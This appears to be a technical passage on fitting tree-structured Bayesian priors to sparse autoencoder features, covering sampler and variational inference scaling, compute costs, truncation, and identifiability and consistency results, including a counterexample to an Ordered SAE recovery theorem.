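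Coherence relies on lists of top words, which latents don't have, but NPMI can measure whether two latents tend to fire together. Suppose punctuation marks are 10% of tokens and commas are 4%. If one latent fires on every punctuation mark and another on every comma, and neither fires on anything else, their NPMI is 0.72. Under full absorption, the punctuation latent doesn't fire on commas, so the NPMI falls to −1. NPMI is symmetric, so it doesn't show which latent is the parent. To find that out, a researcher has to compare how often each latent fires when the other's feature is present. Without absorption, the punctuation latent fires on 100% of commas, and the comma latent fires on 40% of punctuation marks.

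## Can inference scale to the number of activations a large model produces?

Researchers have fitted most topic trees to datasets of a few hundred to a few million documents. An SAE usually trains on hundreds of millions of activations or more, and a Bayesian tree model would have to infer a code for each one. The arithmetic is manageable, but it is harder to set dozens of interdependent on/off variables for every token and to rearrange the tree once its nodes have stabilized.

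### Sampling one document at a time

The standard sampler for hierarchical LDA (hLDA), the topic model based on the nCRP, is collapsed Gibbs sampling. "Collapsed" means that the sampler averages over all possible topics instead of storing an estimate of each. It keeps track of each document's path and each word's level, and updates one document at a time:

1. Remove the document from the tree's counts.
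2. Score every existing path and every possible new branch.
3. Draw a path at random, in proportion to the scores.
4. Draw a new level for each word and add the document back to the counts.

The score of a path $c$ for document $d$ is

$$P_{\text{nCRP}}(c \mid \text{other paths}) \prod_{\ell} P(\text{words of } d \text{ at level } \ell \mid \text{other words at node } c_\ell).$$

Removing and reinserting documents in this way relies on exchangeability, as Blei and colleagues point out.

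The bottleneck is that each document's score depends on where all the other documents are currently placed. If two processors update different documents at once, each works from counts that the other is changing. Chen and colleagues, who developed a faster hLDA sampler in 2017, timed an earlier open-source version on 3,000 *New York Times* articles with 723,000 words. With about 300 topics, 70 sweeps through the articles took 4,200 seconds on one thread.

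### Variational inference

Wang and Blei replaced sampling with optimisation. They approximate the posterior by a product of independent distributions over the paths, the stick-breaking fractions and the topics, and improve each distribution in turn while holding the others fixed. Given the current topics and fractions, a document's path depends only on the words in that document, so multiple processors can work on different documents at once.

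The independence assumption makes the results somewhat worse. When Paisley and colleagues compared models on journal abstracts, the sampler beat the variational nCRP on all three collections. On the largest, with about 900,000 words, the sampler gave held-out words about 8% higher probability.

An ordinary variational algorithm also has to process the whole collection before it updates any topic. For the nested hierarchical Dirichlet process (nHDP), which lets a document use many branches, Paisley and colleagues used stochastic variational inference instead. It takes a random batch of $B$ documents out of $D$, infers which topics produced their words, and moves the topics part of the way towards the result. If $N_{i,w}$ is the running estimate of how often topic $i$ produces word $w$ in the whole collection, and $n_{i,w}$ is the expected count in the batch, the update is

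$$N_{i,w} \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,N_{i,w} + \rho\,\frac{D}{B}\,n_{i,w}.$$

The step size $\rho$ shrinks during training. SAEs also train in batches, often with a learning rate that falls towards the end.

The algorithm chooses each document's subtree by greedy search, adding whichever available node most improves the variational bound until the gain drops below 0.001. During the search, it holds the document's branch and stopping probabilities at their priors so it can score each candidate with a formula instead of an inner optimisation.

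One pass through 1.8 million *New York Times* articles, or about 460 million words, took roughly 20 hours on one desktop computer, and the topics converged within that pass. A pass through 2.7 million Wikipedia pages took about as long. Each run used a tree with room for 1,220 topics.

Newer nested models use similar approximations. *Nested Atoms Model with Application to Clustering Big Population-Scale Single-Cell Data* (2026) applies variational inference to 1.27 million cells from 982 people. It models each cell as a vector with a Gaussian likelihood, so its data are more like activations than word counts are. But a run on 500 million tokens would have about 400 times as many data points.

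### A distributed sampler

Chen and colleagues first tried to make sampling parallel by storing every topic and branch weight explicitly, so that each machine could process its own documents. This was fast but gave worse trees. A new topic's word counts jump from zero to a whole document's worth, so the other machines' copies are immediately out of date. Two machines may also open new topics at the same moment and treat them as one, which mixes two subjects. Once a mixed topic has descendants, separating the subjects requires creating a sibling topic and moving part of the subtree to it, which a sampler that moves one document at a time can hardly ever do.

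Their solution, partially collapsed sampling, averages over the topics with few documents and stores the rest explicitly. In one run with about 500 topics, they stored the topics that had at least 64 documents. There were 427 of these, and they covered 99.7% of the documents, so the machines had to exchange frequent updates for only a small remainder. On the 3,000 articles, the four samplers took the following times for 70 sweeps:

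| Sampler | Time |
|---|---|
| Collapsed, earlier open-source version | 4,200 s |
| Collapsed, new implementation | 87.3 s |
| Partially collapsed | 37.7 s |
| All topics explicit (worse trees) | 29.5 s |

Partial collapsing is 111 times faster than the earlier software, but most of the speedup comes from better code. The new collapsed sampler was already 48 times faster, and partial collapsing made it another 2.3 times faster.

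The method also runs well on many processors. On 8.2 million medical abstracts, ten processors were 8.5 times as fast as one. On 15 million web pages, 100 processors were 7.15 times as fast as ten. Predictions became slightly worse at the highest processor counts. The largest run used 50 machines with 1,200 cores in total. It took seven hours to fit a five-level tree of 1,722 topics to 131 million web pages containing 28 billion words.

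This run is less similar to SAE training than its 28 billion words make it look. Each page follows one path, so a sweep chooses 131 million paths. A tree model of 28 billion activations would need a code for each one, with dozens of active nodes per code.

### Models with a switch for every feature

There is much less evidence about scale for the Indian buffet process (IBP) and related priors. The experiments with correlated features, beta diffusion trees and the cascading IBP all used fewer than 2,000 data points. They tested new models rather than trying to make inference fast, so they don't establish an upper limit on dataset size.

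A basic Gibbs sampler for the IBP visits every switch, compares the fit with the switch on and off, and draws a new setting. With 500 million tokens and 65,536 latents, each sweep covers $3.3 \times 10^{13}$ switches. If the sampler also averages over possible dictionary vectors, every switch depends on the codes of all the other tokens, as in collapsed hLDA. Storing an explicit dictionary removes this dependence between tokens and allows parallel and online methods, but the switches for a single token still depend on one another.

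### How large SAE runs are

A dictionary of 65,536 latents trained on 500 million tokens is typical for research. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) uses these numbers for Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries. The public collections of SAEs are bigger. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues used 14 GPUs to train SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents on 5 to 9 billion tokens. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven models with 544 SAEs, each with up to about 128,000 latents. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

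Some private runs are larger still. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's activations from 136 billion tokens.

| Run | Data points, each with its own code | Nodes or latents | Active per data point |
|---|---|---|---|
| nHDP, Paisley and colleagues | 1.8 million articles | up to 1,220 | about 12 |
| hLDA, Chen and colleagues | 131 million web pages | 1,722 | 5 |
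| SAE, *Size Doesn't Matter* | 500 million activations | 65,536 | 80 |
| SAE, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | 136 billion activations | 2.1 million | 64 |

Multiplying data points by nodes gives a rough measure of size. By this measure, the research-scale SAE is about 145 times as large as the biggest hLDA run, and the GPT-4o SAE is more than a million times as large.

### The cost of one pass

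To estimate the cost of fitting a tree to activations, take Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries. Scoring a node means taking the dot product of its dictionary vector with the activation, which needs 2,304 multiply-adds. For 500 million tokens and 65,536 nodes, the total is

$$5 \times 10^8 \times 65{,}536 \times 2{,}304 \approx 7.5 \times 10^{16} \text{ multiply-adds}.$$

A dense SAE encoder does the same calculation. An H100 GPU peaks at about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations per second, with each multiply-add counted as two operations. At 40% of that speed, one pass would take about six minutes. Computing the activations takes longer, because each token must pass through half of Gemma-2-2B's two billion non-embedding parameters to reach the middle layer. That takes about $5 \times 10^{17}$ multiply-adds, seven times as many as the scoring.

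Actual training times support this estimate. Chanin trained SAEs on 1.5 billion language-model tokens in about 12 hours each on one H100. At that rate, 500 million tokens would take about four hours. SAEs with 4,096 latents took 20 to 30 minutes on 200 million synthetic samples, which didn't require running a language model. Ten scoring passes per token would add about an hour to a four-hour run, so scoring is not the obstacle.

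A sequential sampler would still be too slow, because a GPU reaches these speeds only when it processes many tokens together, loading each dictionary vector once for the whole batch. A sampler that finishes one token before starting the next has to read the full dictionary, about 300 megabytes, for every token. At the H100's memory speed of about 3.35 terabytes per second, each read takes about 90 microseconds. Even if one read were enough to choose all of a token's switches, one sweep through 500 million tokens would take over 12 hours, and 70 sweeps would take about five weeks.

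### Switches that depend on one another

One read isn't enough, because the latents on a token share the work of reconstruction. If latent $i$ contributes $a_i \mathbf{d}_i$, the squared error is

$$\Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \sum_i a_i \mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert^2 - 2\sum_i a_i\, \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i + \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\, \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j.$$

The last sum links every pair of active latents. If it contained only the terms with $i=j$, each latent would contribute separately to the error. An algorithm could then compute the exact posterior over a tree of switches by passing messages between parents and children, in time proportional to the number of nodes.

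In a superposed dictionary, the cross terms are small but numerous. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a typical dot product of $1/\sqrt{2304} = 1/48$. With 40 active latents of strength 1, an unrelated latent's score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40}/48 \approx 0.13$. Among 65,536 latents, the largest of these accidental scores would be about 0.57. A single pass can therefore find features with strength 1, but it can't reliably distinguish a real feature of strength 0.4 from interference.

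Greedy search deals with much of this by subtracting each chosen latent before looking for the next one. A tree reduces the computation because a child becomes a candidate only once its parent is active. Suppose there are 40 top-level nodes, each with 40 children and 1,600 grandchildren, for a total of 65,640 nodes. A token with 40 active nodes then has at most 1,640 candidates. Rescoring all of them after every choice takes at most 65,600 dot products, about as many as one dense encoder pass. The search still needs 40 consecutive steps per token, but a GPU can process thousands of tokens in parallel.

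Greedy search can miss features, though. If "punctuation mark" has strength 0.1 on a token and its child "comma" has strength 1, the parent may not improve the fit enough to enter the code, and then the search never reaches the child.

Variational inference with independent switches also ignores posterior dependence between features. Suppose the dictionary contains the punctuation direction $\mathbf{g}$, the comma direction $\mathbf{s}$, and a merged vector $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$. On a comma, either the first two should be on or only the third. If the true posterior gives each option a probability of 1/2, three independent switches, each on with probability 1/2, produce a correct combination only a quarter of the time. Optimisation therefore tends to settle on one option, and the starting point can determine which one. If it settles on the merged vector, absorption occurs.

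### Changing the tree

A nonparametric tree model has to learn which nodes exist and where they attach, as well as the codes. Wang and Blei included moves that split or merge nodes. Chen and colleagues point out that the computation these moves require typically grows with the square of the number of topics. There are about 1.5 million pairs to merge for 1,722 topics, and 2.1 billion for 65,536 latents. Considering only siblings in the 40-way tree reduces the 2.1 billion to 1.3 million, but two latents for the same concept may sit under different parents.

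A tree move also changes which codes are allowed. Placing the comma node under "punctuation mark" requires the parent to be active for every comma. If absorption has already turned the parent off for commas, the correct move would probably be rejected when evaluated with the old codes. The algorithm has to revise millions of codes and both dictionary vectors before the new tree can score better.

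Random sampling doesn't escape such traps easily. Chen and colleagues found that drawing a path was almost deterministic, because the log probabilities of different paths can differ by hundreds. Activations have the same problem. For an activation with 2,304 entries, a 10% larger squared error lowers the log probability by about 115, so the sampler would almost never choose the worse code, even as a step towards a better tree.

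Careful initialisation helps somewhat. Chen and colleagues start with no documents and add them in batches, so the tree grows while it is still easy to change. For the first 32 sweeps, they also average over the levels of a document's words when choosing its path. Otherwise, every other path looks worse than it is because the current levels suit the current path. This improved predictions for both the collapsed and partially collapsed samplers. For activations, the equivalent would be to average over the strengths of the latents when choosing switches.

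### Storing the codes

Gibbs samplers must store every data point's code between sweeps. The codes for 500 million tokens with 40 active latents each take 80 gigabytes, at two bytes for each latent's index and two for its strength. The activations take 2.3 terabytes at 16-bit precision. At the size of the GPT-4o run, the codes would take about 50 terabytes, with four-byte indices. A large laboratory could manage these amounts, but a method that stored a probability for every latent on every token would need 66 terabytes even for the 500-million-token run.

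Stochastic variational inference avoids storing the codes by discarding them after each batch and inferring them again when the same data return. An SAE also keeps no codes, because its encoder can recompute them in one step. A neural encoder that predicts the posterior would let a tree model recompute its codes in one step too.

### What truncation leaves of "the data choose the size"

No computer can store an infinite tree, so most variational methods truncate it by setting a maximum number of nodes. Paisley and colleagues allowed 20 nodes at the top level, 10 children for each, and 5 children for each of those, for a total of $20 + 200 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}220$ nodes. Their Wikipedia model used only a small subset of these. *Nested Atoms Model* also uses truncation, and suggests raising the limits if the fitted model reaches them.

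Strictly, the prior remains infinite and only the approximate posterior is finite. In practice, the limits can cut off a lot of the prior. With stick-breaking fractions from Beta$(1,\alpha)$, the average length of stick left after $T$ breaks is $\big(\alpha/(1+\alpha)\big)^T$. Paisley and colleagues set $\alpha = 5$, so before seeing any data the limits exclude the following shares on average:

| Children allowed | Share of the parent's stick beyond the limit |
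|---|---|
| 20 (top level) | 2.6% |
| 10 (second level) | 16% |
| 5 (third level) | 40% |

Their limit at the third level is therefore a substantial assumption about the tree's shape, although fitting the data may require fewer nodes than the expected number under the prior.

Truncation also prevents mix-ups between nodes created independently on different processors, because all the processors share the same numbered nodes from the start. The designer must now choose a maximum number of children at each level, which resembles choosing the group sizes in a Matryoshka SAE. But an unnecessarily large maximum should do little harm here, because the surplus nodes can stay empty.

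This works only if the maximum is well above the number of features needed, which grows with the data. For example, the power-law IBP with 40 active features per token, and its exponent set to give 65,536 features at 500 million tokens, would give about 360,000 at 136 billion tokens. A dictionary of 2.1 million latents would leave plenty of spare capacity, but with a dictionary of 65,536, the maximum would determine the number of features inferred.

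Large datasets also make the prior less effective at limiting the number of nodes. By the usual large-sample approximation, a new dictionary vector with 2,304 free entries incurs a penalty of about $\tfrac{2304}{2}\ln n$ in log probability if $n$ tokens use it. With 65,536 latents and 40 active per token, the average latent is active on about 305,000 of the 500 million tokens. The penalty for its vector is then about 14,500, or 0.05 per token that uses it. The model will keep a node that improves the fit even slightly on that many tokens, whether or not the node represents a separate feature. The number of nodes in use could therefore keep rising until it reaches the limit.

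Standard SAE training would make this worse. *Qwen-Scope* uses an auxiliary loss to reduce the number of dead latents, and almost all of its SAEs finish with a negligible number. In a truncated tree model, unused nodes are evidence that the maximum was large enough. An auxiliary loss that made the model use every node would remove that evidence, and the designer's maximum would again determine the dictionary size.

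## Would the true features and the true tree be recovered?

Even if we could fit a tree-structured prior to billions of activations without shortcuts, the result would be of little use if many different dictionaries and trees explained the activations equally well. A model is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines its parameters, apart from harmless changes such as renumbering the latents. Identifiability is a separate question for the dictionary, the number of features and the tree.

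### When the data determine the dictionary

Swapping two latents, or doubling a dictionary vector's length while halving its latent's strength, leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Fixing every vector's length at one prevents the rescaling. The remaining ambiguity depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent. If at most $m$ features are active at once and the spark is above $2m$, each activation has only one code with $m$ or fewer active latents. If there were two such codes, their difference would give a linear dependence among at most $2m$ vectors, which is impossible when the spark is above $2m$.

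Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, adapt a classical result to show that the same condition identifies the dictionary itself, up to order and scale. The theorem assumes that the activations are noiseless and that every combination of up to $m$ features can occur. An ordinary SAE has no such guarantee because its design doesn't constrain the spark, although researchers can check the spark of a trained dictionary.

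Random directions easily pass the spark test. Any 2,304 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions are linearly independent, so the spark is 2,305, and 40 active features require a spark of only 81. But learned directions aren't random, and computing the spark of a given dictionary is NP-hard. A sufficient test that is easier to compute requires every pair of vectors to have a cosine below $1/(2m-1)$, which is about 0.013 for 40 features. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.021, so random directions fail this test even though they satisfy the spark condition.

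A hierarchy violates the assumption about combinations, since "comma" never occurs without "punctuation mark". Write $z_g$ and $z_s$ for the strengths of the two features. For any number $\lambda$,

$$z_g\,\mathbf{g} + z_s\,\mathbf{s} = (z_g + \lambda z_s)\,\mathbf{g} + z_s\,(\mathbf{s} - \lambda\mathbf{g}).$$

Both sides give the same activation. With $\lambda = -1$ and equal strengths, the right-hand side is the absorbing solution, so we can't rule out absorption from the activations alone. But if "comma" is sometimes much stronger than "punctuation mark", a negative $\lambda$ would require a negative strength, which an SAE doesn't allow. Then $\lambda$ must be at least 0, and both latents fire on the right tokens, although the comma vector is still undetermined.

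### What SAEs of different sizes and seeds learn

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that worsened it duplicated something already there. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest.

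Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Six latents can represent three colours and three shapes, with two active on each object. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active on each object. The sparsity penalty favours the nine even if colour and shape are independent.

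To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the dictionary vectors of a 49,152-latent SAE. The second SAE rebuilt each vector from about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". The vector for Albert Einstein, for example, split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the meta-latents picked the right original latent out of five 73% of the time. But the meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors. The model under study could also have a genuine Einstein feature whose direction overlaps with those of related features, so a readable decomposition doesn't prove that the original latent was a mixture.

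Even when the data determine the true dictionary, training can fail to find it, and changing only the random seed can also change the dictionary learned. Wang and colleagues made synthetic data from 100 random vectors in 80 dimensions, with five active per sample, which satisfies the spark condition. They trained ordinary SAEs with ten seeds and matched their latents. The average cosine similarity was 0.57 between two runs and 0.48 between a run and the true dictionary.

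### Atomic features

Feature splitting seems to suggest that SAEs have no fixed set of features to find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, instead assume that a model's representations are sparse sums of fixed "atoms", with $M$ atoms in the true dictionary and at most $K$ active at once. They prove that if every combination of $K$ atoms occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, any dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents that fits exactly must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them at once.

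Their main theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to fit exactly. Let $p_i$ be how often atom $i$ occurs, and $T(m)$ the total frequency of all atoms after the $m$ most common. A nearly optimal dictionary of size $m$ contains a close match to every atom with

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

for some constant $C$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so the dictionary recovers more atoms and keeps the ones it already had. The authors also checked their theorems in the proof language Lean.

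The guarantee is weak, though. If the $i$th most common atom has frequency proportional to $i^{-1.5}$, the guaranteed number of atoms grows like $m^{1/3}$, so doubling that number requires a dictionary eight times larger. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations than the guarantee implies.

A separate theorem covers families in which a parent has two children and exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. It guarantees latents that fire on the right inputs, but because of the identity above, it doesn't guarantee that their directions are right. It also predicts that if a general latent disappears as the dictionary grows, it should come back in a still larger dictionary.

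The test used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. One general latent, for words starting with "a", disappeared and returned as predicted. The table shows the share of words with each prefix that activated the best "a" latent.

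| SAE size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the smallest SAE, this latent mixed the parent direction with a little of each child, as in feature hedging. At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each contained part of the "a" direction. In the largest SAE, the parent and children had their own latents. But the large SAEs also had 128 active latents per text instead of 32, and the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 as well. Too few active latents may therefore explain splitting better than too small a dictionary.

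Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches the opposite conclusion for the L1 penalty. Dorrell derives a condition that any two latents must satisfy at a local optimum. Let $\theta$ be the angle between their dictionary vectors, and suppose the second latent's strength is centred at zero and scaled so that its lowest value is −1. Then $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of values that the second latent takes while the first is off. Independent latents easily satisfy this condition. But if the first latent is "punctuation mark" and the second is "comma", the second is always off when the first is off, so the range is the single value −1. The cosine must then be 1, which makes the two vectors identical. So no local optimum can have faithful latents for both a parent and its child, however wide the dictionary is.

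As the dictionary widens, the L1 penalty also favours ever finer latents, until each direction in which data points lie has its own latent. Dorrell checked an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no violations of the condition among about 14 million ordered pairs of latents.

The two theories reach different conclusions mainly because they assume different kinds of sparsity. Under an L1 penalty, a second active latent always adds to the loss. Under a hard limit of $K$ active latents, it adds nothing to the loss until the limit is reached. The persistence that Peng and colleagues found therefore doesn't carry over to L1-trained SAEs, and it hasn't been shown for the token-by-token activations that most SAEs use. Their theory also requires $K$ to be about right, and it doesn't rule out splitting in a dictionary with more than $M$ latents. For a tree prior, the assumption about codes can thus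 determine whether a hierarchy is recoverable at all.

### Ordered SAEs and their recovery theorem

An Ordered SAE tries to make training runs agree by putting a reconstruction error on every prefix, as in nested dropout. Wang and colleagues measure two things. Stability is the average cosine between matched latents, and orderedness is the rank correlation between their positions. On the synthetic data described above, the results were:

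| Model | Stability between seeds | Stability against the truth | Orderedness against the truth | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Ordered SAE | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The Ordered SAE's low reconstruction error is odd, because the ordinary SAE optimises only reconstruction and could learn the same dictionary. The ordinary runs probably got stuck in poor local optima. On a smaller synthetic dataset with 32 true vectors used almost equally often, ordinary TopK, Matryoshka and Ordered SAEs all reached a stability of about 0.9. The Ordered SAE still recovered the order better than the other two, but its score was only about 0.5.

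On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 latents, orderedness between seeds was close to 0.8 for the Ordered SAE. For the fixed-prefix Matryoshka SAE, it was near zero within the first group of 128 latents and about 0.5 over longer prefixes. The Ordered SAE's stability advantage over the random-prefix version disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and 2,048 latents. Experiments on a smaller model, Pythia-70M, suggest that late latents barely move from their starting values. Two Ordered SAEs with the same starting weights but different training text had an orderedness near 1, so some agreement between runs can come from the initialisation.

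Wang and colleagues also state an exact recovery theorem that, if the spark is above $2m$ and all strengths are nonnegative, every dictionary that minimises the average prefix error is the true one, with its vectors in order of frequency. The proof relies on a lemma that any such minimiser also minimises the error of the full dictionary. Neither the lemma nor the theorem is true in general.

For a counterexample, take two true vectors of length one with a cosine of 0.8. The first occurs alone on 60% of samples and the second alone on the other 40%, always with strength 1. Allow one active latent per sample, and give the one-latent prefix and the full dictionary a weight of 1/2 each. The spark condition holds because the two vectors are linearly independent. With the true dictionary, the full error is zero and the one-latent prefix misses the second vector completely on 40% of samples, so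 the loss is

$$\tfrac12(0.4) + \tfrac12(0) = 0.20.$$

If the first vector is instead the unit vector that best fits all the samples, and it is used for every sample, the average squared error is one minus the larger eigenvalue of $0.6\,\mathbf{a}_1\mathbf{a}_1^\top + 0.4\,\mathbf{a}_2\mathbf{a}_2^\top$, which is about 0.096. The second latent never fires, so both prefixes have this error and the loss is 0.096. This merged vector is the global optimum, although its full-dictionary error isn't zero.

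The proof has two errors. It assumes that the product of the residual errors and the last latent's strengths can't be zero because neither factor is, but the product is zero whenever the residuals are uncorrelated with those strengths. It also rules out the case where the last latent never fires, on the grounds that removing that latent would lower the loss. Removing an unused latent doesn't change the loss, and in the counterexample the last latent never fires.

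The counterexample needs overlapping vectors. At a cosine of 0.8, the merged vector beats the true dictionary once the one-latent prefix has more than 24% of the weight. This threshold rises to 59% at a cosine of 0.5 and 90% at 0.2. Random vectors in 80 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.11, which may be why the Ordered SAE did well on the synthetic data despite the faulty theorem.

The claim about frequency order also fails, even for orthogonal vectors. Suppose the rarer vector has strength 2 instead of 1. Putting the common vector first gives a loss of $\tfrac12(0.4 \times 4) = 0.8$, while putting the rarer one first gives $\tfrac12(0.6) = 0.3$, so the rarer vector comes first. As in Matryoshka training, the order depends on strength as well as frequency.

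### Would a Bayesian model find the right number of features?

An estimate of the number of features is consistent if it converges to the true number as the amount of data grows. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, studied a simple case in which the data came from one standard normal distribution and the model was a Dirichlet process mixture of normal clusters with the correct variance. As the amount of data grows, the posterior probability that there is exactly one cluster goes to 0 instead of 1.

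The seating formula partly explains why. With $\alpha = 1$, the prior probability that all $N$ customers share a table is $1/N$. The probability that exactly one sits alone and the rest share a table is $1/(N-1)$, because any of the $N$ customers could be the one alone. So the prior makes one unnecessary cluster about as probable as none, however large $N$ is. The data do little to correct this, because giving a point its own cluster multiplies the likelihood by a factor that averages about 1.

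*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013) proves the result for many kinds of cluster and for the Pitman–Yor process, a power-law relative of the Dirichlet process. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) generalises it further. The 2013 paper attributes the inconsistency to misuse of the prior rather than to the prior. A Dirichlet process assumes infinitely many clusters, so it is poorly suited to counting a finite number. It can still estimate the overall distribution well, because the extra clusters can have tiny weights.

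These tiny clusters are probably harmless for activations. In 2,304 dimensions, if the cluster means vary as much as the noise, a typical point is about $10^{97}$ times less probable in a cluster by itself than in the shared one. The ratio of the first probability to the second still averages 1, but only because of points so rare that no real dataset would contain any.

Ascolani and colleagues show in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022) that putting a prior on $\alpha$ also makes the number of clusters consistent for certain finite mixtures. This works because the probability of an extra cluster is proportional to $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ shrinks as more points join existing clusters. But it shrinks slowly. With one true cluster and a flat prior near zero, its posterior mean is about $1/\ln N$, which is 0.05 for 500 million tokens.

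The bigger problem is that the model's assumptions about the data are never exactly right. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) puts a prior directly on a finite number of clusters, which gives a consistent estimate of that number if the model is correct. But it also warns that if the true clusters aren't exactly normal, the estimated number should grow without limit. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) shows that this happens even when the assumed cluster shape is only slightly wrong. Several normal clusters fit a slightly skewed cluster better than a single normal cluster does, and this advantage grows in proportion to $N$, while the penalty for an extra cluster grows only like $\ln N$.

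The same would be true of a dictionary. If the direction of "comma" changes slightly with context, two comma latents fit better than one. As calculated earlier, the penalty for a new dictionary vector is only about 0.05 natural-log units per token that uses it, so even a tiny improvement in fit would outweigh it.

Results for the Indian buffet process (IBP) are more positive but assume the model is correct. *Posterior Contraction Rates of the Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Processes* (2013) gives convergence rates for a simple model with binary factors. In *Posterior Contraction Rate of Sparse Latent Feature Models with Application to Proteomics* (2019), Li, Zhou and colleagues prove that the posterior over the feature matrix converges to the true matrix if that matrix is sparse enough.

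There seems to be no IBP theorem as damaging as Miller and Harrison's, but simulations show a similar tendency. Ohn (2022), in *The convergent Indian buffet process*, simulated data with four true factors and 50 to 300 observed variables. The standard IBP overestimated the number of factors, increasingly so as the number of variables grew. Ohn's alternative, in which the total number of dishes (factors) approaches a Poisson distribution with a fixed mean $\gamma$ instead of growing forever, stayed accurate. The customers in this model are the observed variables rather than the data points, so the result doesn't directly predict what more tokens would do.

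The answer can also depend heavily on the prior. Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering*, compared three priors on simulated data with 500 samples:

| Prior | Factors found, 5 true | Factors found, 10 true |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative gamma process | 13 | 22 |
| Cumulative shrinkage process | 4 | 10 |
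| Dirichlet process over dictionary vectors | 5 | 10 |

For the last prior, which is their own, they prove that it won't underestimate the number of factors when the dictionary has a fixed maximum size. That it won't overestimate the number is still a conjecture. *A Bayesian sparse factor model with adaptive posterior concentration* (2023) proves full consistency for a different prior, but requires the true number of factors to grow no faster than $\log(\max(p,n))/\log n$, for $n$ samples of $p$ variables. Here the samples are tokens and the variables are activation entries. Tokens outnumber activation entries, so the ratio is 1 and the theorem allows only a bounded number of factors. None of these results seems able to justify a count of 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions.

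### Which vector belongs to the parent?

Now suppose that the number of features and the tree's links are known. The vectors can still be ambiguous. Take a parent with vector $\mathbf{g}$ and children with vectors $\mathbf{s}_1, \dots, \mathbf{s}_C$, and suppose exactly one child is active whenever the parent is, with the same strength. Add any vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the parent and subtract it from every child:

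$$(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{v}) + (\mathbf{s}_c - \mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}_c$$

Every reconstruction and every on/off switch stays the same. The data determine each sum $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}_c$ but not how it is divided between $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{s}_c$. Choosing $\mathbf{v} = -\mathbf{g}$ makes the parent's vector zero.

Tokens on which only the parent is active would reduce the ambiguity, because they show $\mathbf{g}$ directly. Tree-structured stick-breaking allows such tokens, but a nested Chinese restaurant process (nCRP) of fixed depth doesn't. Independent variation in the strengths would also help. If the parent has at least two children, the only ambiguity left would then be the shifts along $\mathbf{g}$ in the identity with $\lambda$.

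Otherwise, the prior determines the solution. If each child vector has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and the parent vector has a flat prior, the most probable solution minimises $\sum_c \lVert \mathbf{s}_c - \mathbf{v} \rVert^2$. The parent $\mathbf{v}$ is then the average of the $\mathbf{s}_c$, and the child vectors $\mathbf{s}_c - \mathbf{v}$ sum to zero. If the parent has the same Gaussian prior as the children, $\mathbf{v}$ is that average multiplied by $C/(C+1)$.

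The table shows this calculation for a punctuation parent with three children, "comma", "full stop" and "question mark", whose vectors have length one and are orthogonal to $\mathbf{g}$ and to each other. The Gaussian prior favours a small total squared length. The L1 column gives total strength per token after rescaling every dictionary vector to length one.

| Parent vector | Total squared length of the four vectors | L1 penalty per token |
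|---|---|---|
| none (each child holds $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}_c$) | 6.00 | 1.41 |
| $\mathbf{g}$ | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| average of the family | 3.33 | 1.97 |
| 3/4 of that average | 3.00 | 1.73 |

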